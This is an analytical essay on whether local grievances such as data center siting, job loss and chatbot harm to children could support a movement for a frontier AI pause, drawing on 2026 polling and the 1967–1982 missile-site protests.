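# Local and everyday grievances as a basis for mass opposition to AI

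## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and Britain comes from two groups that have only recently begun to work together. The smaller group is activists who want companies or governments to stop, or at least slow, work on the most capable AI systems. They think such systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, a worry called extinction concern. The larger group is scattered and includes residents who fight data centers (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs), workers who expect software to take their jobs, and parents who blame chatbots for harm to their children. These people have concrete grievances, meaning harms they can point to in their own lives, such as a higher electricity bill, a lost job or an injured child.

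About 200 people came to Stop the AI Race, a protest against extinction risk in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, which was then the largest AI safety protest in US history according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months earlier, hundreds of people had crowded into a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, to oppose one data center. The comparison is a little unfair to the San Francisco activists, because their head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, says they never tried for the biggest possible crowd and picked a demand that company leaders and staff might accept. But San Francisco has roughly a hundred times as many residents as Howell Township, so tactics alone probably don't explain the difference in turnout.

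Could concrete grievances be the basis of a mass movement against AI? If so, would that movement support a halt to the most advanced systems, or would it draw activists away from that goal? The answer matters in practice to people who want a halt. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with their campaign group, PauseAI, but said she could not act without public support. They argue that politicians face no constituency that cares about existential risk. Voters who are angry about their electricity bills already form a constituency, but it is far from clear that anyone can persuade them to support a pause.

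### What a pause would stop

A frontier pause is a halt or enforced slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, by company agreement, law or treaty. It would mainly restrict training, the computing that creates a model, and would mostly not affect inference, the computing that runs a finished model for its users. The day after a pause took effect, chatbots would still answer, employers could keep replacing staff with the models already on sale, and the data centers that serve those models would use as much power as before. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to win support for a pause from people with concrete grievances.

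A data center moratorium, by contrast, is a temporary legal ban on approving or building data centers. It applies whether the data centers are meant for training or inference, and companies can still train new models on the computers they already have. The two measures overlap because larger training runs need more computers, but a moratorium would have to cover a large area for a long time before it held back a leading company.

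Campaigners and executives also mean different things when they talk about pausing or slowing AI. The marchers of Stop the AI Race want a conditional pause. At a later march in July, they demanded that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab "credibly does the same" (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Sloan, who marched, adds that he would have stayed away from a protest on the general theme that AI is bad. An executive who agrees to the demand gives up nothing until all the competitors agree too, which makes it easy to grant but rather weak. Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, pressed a version of it in September 2025 with a two-and-a-half-week hunger strike outside the office of Google DeepMind. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, whether he would advocate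 a pause that all the other companies joined, and he replied, "I think so." The demand doesn't specify which labs count as major, what would make a promise credible or how long everyone would wait. According to Understanding AI, that vagueness helped bring a larger coalition together.

PauseAI wants a treaty, and da Rui and Fournes describe the end state as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. Unlike a conditional promise, a treaty would bind companies and countries that would never volunteer, but it would be difficult to achieve because several major powers would have to agree. Some advocates would pause before negotiating. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious,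 and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without falling behind.

A third idea is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. The ban has no end date and in principle allows any AI short of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas combined such a ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI in a September 2026 bill, which Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* links to. The hard part is drafting the law, which would need a test for superintelligence that regulators could apply before a company built it.

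In the same month, the leaders of the biggest labs endorsed pacing, which means slowing the improvement of models so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, called on companies to do this. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had all backed him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their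 own successors.

Whether pacing counts as a frontier pause depends on enforcement. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of the frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown without calling for one to begin. In September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Neither document enforces a slowdown, so neither amounts to a pause. Amodei's proposed speed limits might, if Congress enacted them. Lifland thinks even that would fall short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Others distrust Amodei's motive. On the day the first essay appeared, Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs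 call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had accused him of seeking to concentrate power in Anthropic.

A person in a crowd holding a sign that says "slow down" could be supporting any of these proposals, including the one the companies themselves prefer.

### How a grievance becomes a movement

Many people are unhappy about something but never attend a meeting about it. Several conditions usually have to be met together for a complaint to grow into a movement. They are easiest to see in a siting fight, a local dispute over whether a facility may be built in a particular place.

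A grievance begins with a harm that people feel or expect to feel, even if experts would not consider it large. Water use is the reason press accounts most often give for local opposition to data centers, yet Understanding AI points out that data centers use little water compared with factories or farms. At this stage, residents need only be able to picture their own wells running dry and have someone to blame. Unlike a dry summer, a data center has a named developer and, often, a large technology company behind it.

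A veto point is a decision at which opponents can stop a project, typically a rezoning vote. The vote has a set date, residents can get to the meeting after work, and the officials who vote have to live among the people watching them. AI companies don't need to win a comparable public vote before their next training run. This largely explains why pause activists have gone on hunger strike outside company offices and addressed their speeches to employees. They are trying to persuade the only people who can make the decision.

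The fourth ingredient is an organization, because anger at one meeting fades unless somebody keeps a list of who came and arranges the next one. Da Rui and Fournes emphasize this because they expect a shocking event to create a brief opportunity for political change, and they argue that only a movement that already exists will be able to use it.

The last step is scale shift, the spread of a conflict from separate local disputes to coordinated action at a higher level. By the spring of 2026, for instance, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centers. Scale shift also creates a new danger, because an industry that is losing in the states can seek preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. A single defeat at the federal level can undo many smaller victories.

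Real movements don't always follow this order. The movement concerned with extinction from AI had thinkers and organizations long before it had a large following, and it started with national and global demands. It has people to blame, but it lacks a harm that people feel and a veto point. Joining forces with people who have both is an obvious way to make up for that.

Three more terms help in judging whether such an alliance could work. The first is salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they choose priorities or vote, as distinct from whether they agree with a statement about it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still vote based on their power bill. Electricity prices were salient in Georgia, where Democrats won seats on the state's Public Service Commission for the first time in over 20 years by promising lower rates.

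Frame bridging means presenting separate complaints as parts of one problem. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First does this by tracing worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to a single cause, the unaccountable power of AI's investors and executives.

Goal displacement happens when an organization replaces its original aim with another, often one that is easier to pursue or brings in more supporters. The commentator Anton Leicht fears this would happen to a populist AI safety movement. He told Transformer that such a movement would try to address everyone's concerns and end up dropping extinction risk. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the legislation will leave out the concerns of people who stay out of politics.

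### Four questions and the choice of cases

Four questions let us compare disputes that seem to have little in common, such as a fight over a missile site, a screenwriters' strike and a march on OpenAI. How many people did the dispute mobilize? What did they demand? Would meeting the demand slow frontier AI? Did people stay active after a win or a loss?

Even a single protest can be hard to count. Transformer put the March gathering in San Francisco at anywhere from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. A signature, an evening at a hearing and a month on strike are also not worth the same. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a formula from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that political leaders respond to a combination of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, so a big crowd that never returns would score only on numbers.

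Demands need close reading because people who share a slogan can disagree a good deal about what they want. The partners in Irreplaceable's "Freeze AI Now" walkout of October 20, 2026 included a nurses' union, climate groups, a consumer organization and Stop the AI Race. At the San Francisco rally, which about two dozen people attended, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers," according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). A person carrying that sign might be content with a better cooling system, without a freeze on AI.

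Popular campaigns are most likely to disappoint pause advocates in their effect on frontier AI. When a developer withdrew a data center proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north, in Stokes County. The residents of Matthews got what they wanted, and the industry lost some time. A union contract that stops studios from replacing writers with AI protects the writers but doesn't directly affect what an AI company trains next. For disputes that predate modern AI, the equivalent question is whether local victories slowed the wider arms race or the building of reactors, or only moved a facility somewhere else.

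Understanding AI doubts that people who defeat a data center in their own neighborhood will stay engaged with larger questions about AI. This is a guess, and one reason to study past movements whose outcomes are known is to test it.

The fights over missile sites and nuclear reactors between 1967 and 1982 are the nearest historical match to the present situation because they involved both a local facility and a danger to the whole world. Writers on AI already draw on this period, and *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) looks for lessons in the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Disputes over toxic waste and fracking (drilling that cracks rock to release oil or gas) lack the threat of extinction but work more like data center fights, and they are useful because some spread well beyond the towns where they began while others did not. Among current grievances, data centers, jobs and harm to children stand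 out because people have already organized around each of them. The attempts to link these causes to concern about extinction, in one federal bill and a handful of coalitions and marches, are the most direct evidence available, but also the most recent. Irreplaceable launched only in August 2026, and it is too early to know whether the people who walked out in October will still be involved in two years.

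Choosing cases this way favors disputes that drew a crowd, because complaints that never drew one mostly leave no records. The cases are therefore better evidence of what happens to a movement once it exists than of how often a grievance produces one. In the AI industry, for example, many of the factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face virtually no opposition, as Paresh Dave observed in *Wired*, even though the data centers could not run without them.

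## What the public worries about most: polls on everyday harms and extinction

Polls reach people who never go to a hearing or a march, so they can show how common a complaint is before anybody organizes around it. They are also easy to misread. In early summer 2026, more than a quarter of American voters told one pollster that AI was likely to cause human extinction. After the November elections, 1% told another that AI had driven their vote. These results don't conflict, because the first pollster asked what voters thought AI would do and the second asked what drove their vote.

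People can tell a pollster that a harm is likely without being much bothered by it. A retired person, for example, may expect AI to destroy jobs but not worry about it. Asking how worried people are measures concern more directly, but they can say they worry about everything on a list. Asking them to rank AI's harms against each other forces a choice, though only among harms from AI. Asking them to rank AI against inflation, immigration and other political issues comes closest to measuring salience, and AI does worst on these questions. Much of the argument over whether the public cares about extinction comes from people treating answers to one of these questions as if they answered another.

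### What people expect AI to do

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, 71% said it would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% the previous April. In a February Economist/YouGov poll, the share was 63% (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). The results probably differ partly because the polls offered different answer choices. Pew, for example, let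 people say they weren't sure, and 14% did.

Far fewer people worry about losing their own job. Only 30% of the employed people in the Quinnipiac University survey were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. More people also think AI is bad for society than think it is bad for them personally. In October 2026, 57% of Americans said the former and 49% the latter, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In an October 2025 study that Travis M. described in *What's scaring people about AI?* for the research site Clearer Thinking, only 2.4% of participants were more worried about themselves than about society.

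Most people who mention job loss to pollsters still expect it to happen to someone else, which weakens the case for counting it as a concrete grievance. The concern may be becoming more personal, since the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30% in eleven months.

Fewer people expect extinction, and how many depends heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% called extinction likely. In the October ABC News poll, 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could easily call that a high risk without calling it likely. A question about worry gets more agreement. Longterm Wiki reports that 43% of Americans told YouGov in mid-2025 that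 they worried AI could contribute to human extinction. Concern is higher still about a milder event, losing control of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about this.

Most people don't mention AI unprompted when asked what could cause human extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause it in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, far behind climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Respondents could answer without thinking extinction likely. The poll is also more than two years old, and AI has been in the news a great deal since.

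### Worry, and which worry comes first

Three large American surveys in 2026 produced different figures for general unease about AI. Pew's respondents could say the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and 52% said they were more concerned. In an NBC News poll of more than 7,000 adults that September, 70% were more worried than excited, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Pew's middle answer could account for the whole difference, since 37% chose it and splitting them evenly between the two sides would bring the concerned share to about 70%. Quinnipiac University asked about concern and excitement separately and found 80% very or somewhat concerned, though only 38% were very concerned.

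Trends are more informative than levels because the question wording stays the same. In the series that McClain and Park report, the share of people who are concerned jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since. Among adults under 30, however, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Opposition to local data centers has grown much faster. In September 2026, 58% of Americans said they would not support one in their own community, up from 32% the previous December, according to Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a report for the polling project Navigator Research. Energy costs and water were the main reasons. Environmental worry was already common a year earlier, when 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment*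 (2025). That worry had grown by the following autumn, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

The harm that ranks first depends on which options the pollster offers. A Politico poll that Draeger cites asked for people's biggest concern as AI improves, and electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%) both ranked above job loss (21%). Two months later, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that privacy came out worst, with 63% saying AI hurts it, ahead of job creation at 56%. The topics she listed didn't include electricity or extinction.

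Participants in the Clearer Thinking study rated 16 concerns, including superintelligence and giving AI systems more and more control. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest by a clear margin. In the October ABC News poll, 73% considered the hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, the largest share for any concern, followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and economic inequality (54%). Extinction had the lowest share. A different concern ranked first in each of the four lists, and none of them was job loss, which people often assume is the top worry about AI.

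The ranking that activists cite most often comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make responsible AI a public priority. Transformer reported that existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in Seismic's 2025 poll. Seismic's research included both a survey and a separate test of campaign messages. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced the survey, which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that extinction was the weakest theme in all demographics in the message test, which involved 1,063 people, rather than in the survey. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people.

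A message test can help a campaigner choose a leaflet, but it doesn't show what people fear. Someone could fear extinction and still find a leaflet about it off-putting, or think nothing can be done to prevent it. Two of the paper's four authors also work for Seismic, and the paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms. Still, extinction's last place was not a fluke, because it also came last in the ABC poll, whose sponsors had no stake in the question.

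Fear of extinction is more partisan than most other worries about AI. According to ABC News, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of job losses, hacking and people losing the ability to decide for themselves. In theory, a campaign that needs Republican members could therefore recruit them more easily with those worries.

### How much AI counts against everything else

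When people name the country's problems in their own words, AI rarely comes up. In December 2025 it was not among the ten most common answers in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), which asked about priorities for the coming year. Two months later, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) sorted answers about the most important political issue into categories. The economy led with 29%. AI had no category, though an issue named by only 2% of voters, Jeffrey Epstein, had one.

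More people pick AI when a poll lists it and lets them choose several items. Boudreau reports that in September 2026, 16% picked it as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% the previous December, while 60% picked the cost of living. Quoting only the growth or only the gap would be misleading.

Polls about the midterm elections produced the sharpest contradiction. Before the vote, 3% of respondents told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Afterwards, Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, at 1%, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, according to the firm's Brent Buchanan. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which drew on exit polls, reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over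 half of voters. The wording of the questions again explains the difference. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of things a major factor, and few exit poll respondents will say that a topic they dislike had nothing to do with their vote.

Commentators have read these figures in opposite ways. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reviewed three Election Day voter surveys and 145 polls on data centers, and concluded that the election was about affordability, with data centers as the part voters could see. In Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Christian Britschgi replied to such skeptics that 3% was a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers feeds anger about prices. Both accounts connect data centers to the cost of living. Britschgi acknowledges, against his own case, that Democrats who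 featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suspects that every candidate had turned against data centers by then, so the issue no longer set anyone apart, which is plausible but untested.

Voters would probably accept strict rules on AI even though the issue has low salience. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Earlier in the year, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 59% of respondents in a January Fox News poll that Draeger cites thought AI was moving too quickly. Two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a May survey doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI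 is used appropriately* (2026). A legislator who votes to restrict AI would probably please most constituents, but activists face the problem that a legislator who does nothing probably won't lose many votes. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that elites and institutions mostly settle policy on issues of low salience.

Outside the United States, AI's ranking among public concerns also depends on the question. Respondents in Seismic's five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported a survey by the British firm Public First in which just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years invites people to think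 about things that haven't happened yet, which raises AI's ranking. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that people outside Europe and America care more about AI.

### The people who believe it and the people who prioritize it

The poll from The Argument is unusually helpful because it covers both belief in AI extinction and political priorities among the same voters. It found that 27% think extinction from AI is likely and 6% place AI among their top two issues, while 25% think extinction is likely but don't place AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who do both and about 4% who place AI in their top two without thinking extinction is likely.

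| Share of registered voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Only about 2% of voters, or roughly 60 of the 3,008 people in the sample, both think extinction is likely and put AI near the top of their priorities. About twice as many put AI near the top but don't think extinction is likely. They make up around two-thirds of the voters who prioritize AI. The poll doesn't show why they do, but worries about jobs, children and electricity are reasonable guesses.

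Rounding makes these results less exact than they look. The published 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 3. The 6% is rounded too, so the "two-thirds" could be anywhere from about 45% to 85%. Sampling error widens that range, because only about 180 people in the sample prioritized AI. The overlap is certainly small, but it is less certain that most people who prioritize AI reject the idea that extinction is likely.

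In the same table, about 7% of voters who call extinction likely rank AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Given the rounding, that difference is not meaningful. If those proportions held, a campaign that persuaded millions more people to expect extinction would add very few voters who treat AI as a priority. One survey can't prove this, since newly persuaded people might behave differently from those who already agreed, but it is a reason to worry about a strategy that relies only on spreading the warning.

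However, the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A person with a sick parent and rising rent could rank AI third and still care about it a good deal.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with the end of Roe v. Wade, which hurt Republicans in 2022 more than earlier polls had suggested. Results from the same survey offer a hint of this, since voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a salient issue.

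Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They cite web searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare through several famous warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, since it is an extinction threat that did mobilize people. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinion, but they argue that the danger wasn't abstract to viewers because millions of them remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

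John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public, has a simpler explanation. He told Transformer that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference," not persuading them that superintelligence is bad. A sense of powerlessness would explain the flat result in the table at least as well as a fear of death does, because people have little reason to prioritize a danger that their votes don't seem to affect. None of the surveys tests his idea.

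### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the extinction argument have long said it distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by ideology and gender but did not otherwise represent the public.

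Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first two experiments they rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, and in the third they rated all of them. Participants in the first experiment judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome. Those in the second judged how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and those in the third answered all three questions.

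Extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a modest effect from a few minutes of reading, but it counts against the claim that people shut out messages about extinction entirely, at least as far as their beliefs are concerned.

Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though this effect weakened in the third. The one result that supported the critics' view came from the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the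 three studies. In the third and largest experiment, the effect on impact ratings was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Across all groups in that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

Hoes was right to be cautious in the University of Zurich announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that Hoes checked the claim of distraction and it "simply is not true." The earlier experiments included some ranking questions, but the published test of distraction relies on separate ratings, which let people express more concern about extinction without giving up any concern about bias. An activist with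 one free evening a week, a foundation with a fixed budget and a congressional committee with time for one AI bill all have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individual minds but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention still open.

The experiments also measured opinion in 2024, right after people read the headlines, so they can't show what years of campaigning would do. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction crowds out everyday harms, while Leicht worries that in a populist movement everyday harms would crowd out extinction. Hoes and Gilardi don't formally test for that, and a five-headline experiment would be a poor guide to it anyway, because goal displacement happens inside organizations and takes years.

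## Missile sites and nuclear reactors, 1967 to 1982

Researchers can tell whether goal displacement occurred in campaigns that ended long ago. Between 1967 and 1982, Americans fought first over missile bases and then over nuclear power plants. Some groups that opposed the plants later joined the largest campaign against nuclear weapons in US history.

### Why the Army wanted missiles in the suburbs

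In September 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the United States would build a small anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, soon named Sentinel, to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. McNamara was reluctant because he thought a defense against the Soviet Union would fail and speed up the arms race, but President Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" (Spinardi 2010, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*). Sentinel was a compromise, designed to counter the few crude missiles China might have by the 1970s. Ten of its fifteen planned locations were major cities.

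Nuclear weapons were placed there mostly for technical reasons. Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. The long-range Spartan intercepted incoming warheads above the atmosphere, and one base could protect parts of several states. But an attacker could confuse the defenders by releasing balloons, decoys or strips of metal along with the warhead, because radar can't easily tell them apart in space. Radar could pick out the warhead once air resistance had stripped away the lighter objects, but by then the warhead was close to its target. Stopping it took a Sprint, a faster, short-range missile that had to sit near whatever it protected. Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, who managed the program, gave this explanation in a January 1969 briefing, printed as the House Committee on Appropriations' *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969).

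The explanation was less convincing for Chicago, where the Army planned to install only Spartans. Representative Sidney Yates told the committee that an Army colonel had conceded that a disused air base in Wisconsin would protect the city equally well against a primitive attack. Starbird replied that China might develop decoys later, and that the Army could then substitute short-range interceptors, though it had no plans to. Roman Pucinski, a Chicago congressman who supported Sentinel, said that adding Sprints would make the system very effective against the Soviet Union. A suburban site therefore kept open the option of the larger system that McNamara had warned against, so the residents' question about why the missiles had to be so close also concerned the arms race, whether or not they realized it.

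### Residents and physicists

The Army had already begun placing nuclear-armed Nike-Hercules missiles around cities in 1958, and Starbird told the committee that nobody had complained about them. The Army had never disclosed which bases held the warheads.

People often learned about Sentinel from scientists. When Army engineers began test drilling around Chicago in late 1968, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory noticed and told the press (Selk 1969, *Sentinel in the Backyard*). Five scientists formed the West Suburban Concerned Scientists Group. They argued that a base would make Chicago a target for Soviet missiles and that a warhead might explode by accident (Baucom 1989, *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*). Pucinski complained that scientists who worked safely with nuclear material at Argonne every day were now telling their neighbors not to trust the safeguards.

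Some members of the alliance wanted the missile sites moved, while others opposed the whole system. Representative Thomas Pelly reported a petition with more than 3,000 names from Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, which had about 8,800 residents. Pelly and the county commissioners supported Sentinel, but the commissioners wanted the base elsewhere in the county. Pelly's objections were about schools, well water and land prices. The city council of Highland Park, Illinois, likewise asked the Army to find a less populated area. But Robert McClory, whose district included the Chicago site, told the committee that about nine-tenths of his letters opposed the whole system. People who write to Congress are not typical, and McClory added that many who spoke to him in person supported or accepted the site.

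The biggest confrontation came on January 29, 1969, when 1,800 people went through a snowstorm to a meeting at the high school in Reading, Massachusetts. According to Lang (2015), in the Army account *SMDC History*, a newspaper had found no organized opposition in the town a few months earlier, and many in the crowd came from other towns and even other states. The Army Corps of Engineers had come to discuss utilities, housing and schools, but the audience wanted to talk about accidental explosions and shouted the speakers down. Immediately afterwards George Rathjens, who had advised President Kennedy and attended the meeting, joined two other former advisers in urging Senator Edward Kennedy to oppose the missile system. On February 6, the Pentagon stopped all work on the sites.

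### Moving the sites

The halt may also have had causes other than protest. President Nixon had ordered a review of nuclear strategy when he took office on January 20, and the Soviet Union had offered arms talks the same day. But Spinardi quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, as writing that the purpose of the halt was "to pull the teeth of public criticism." In March another adviser told Nixon that Johnson's version of the system had no chance in the Senate. Local protest probably influenced the halt more than anything that followed.

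On March 14, Nixon announced a replacement called Safeguard. It would have up to twelve sites, and the first two would protect fields of American missiles in Montana and North Dakota, so that the United States could still retaliate after a Soviet attack. In a statement held by the Minnesota Historical Society, Nixon said that he had moved the sites away from major cities because the system could not defend cities. A buried missile silo is in fact much easier to defend. Baucom notes that the move also took the warheads out of the suburbs and spared the administration from choosing which cities to protect.

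The government had moved the facility but kept the program. Spinardi calls the technical difference between Sentinel and Safeguard slight, and the National Security Archive describes their missions as essentially the same. Safeguard even kept Sentinel's large radars, which were poorly suited to its new purpose because an attacker could disable a whole site by destroying its single missile radar.

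Relocation is an effective answer to a siting fight because it satisfies some opponents and not others, and data center developers can use it too. Yates, who had voted against Sentinel, had told the committee chairman that he would be "much more inclined" to support it if the sites moved away from population centers. In the places that received the new sites, construction money could matter more than fear. A 1969 article in *The Nation*, quoted on SRMSC, a website about the North Dakota complex, says the prospect of such money overrode all other considerations in some areas. Still, several hundred people in Fargo came to hear a congressman and an Argonne physicist attack Safeguard. Scientists also continued their opposition nationally, and the Federation of American Scientists (1969) declared its opposition to the new plan less than a week after Nixon announced it.

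The movement against nuclear weapons had lost an everyday grievance in a similar way a few years earlier. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests turned up in wheat and milk, as the historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), and parents had a concrete grievance against the arms race. A treaty in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, and the nuclear powers that signed it carried on testing underground. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* attributes the movement's loss of momentum to the treaty and the Vietnam War. The treaty benefited public health, but it also removed the part of the danger that had reached people through their food.

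### The Senate vote and the treaty

Only a minority of Americans opposed missile defense in 1969. Baucom cites an April poll in which 47% favored deploying an ABM system, 26% opposed it and 27% were undecided. In July, Gallup found that 58% were uninformed or undecided. Safeguard's opponents still came within one vote of stopping it.

Scientists contributed much to the opposition to Safeguard. Congress had traditionally relied on government experts for advice on weapons, but from March 1969 outside scientists testified before several committees, and Spinardi lists every former presidential science adviser among the opponents. Senators were also angry about Vietnam and military spending, and Safeguard gave them a specific program to vote against.

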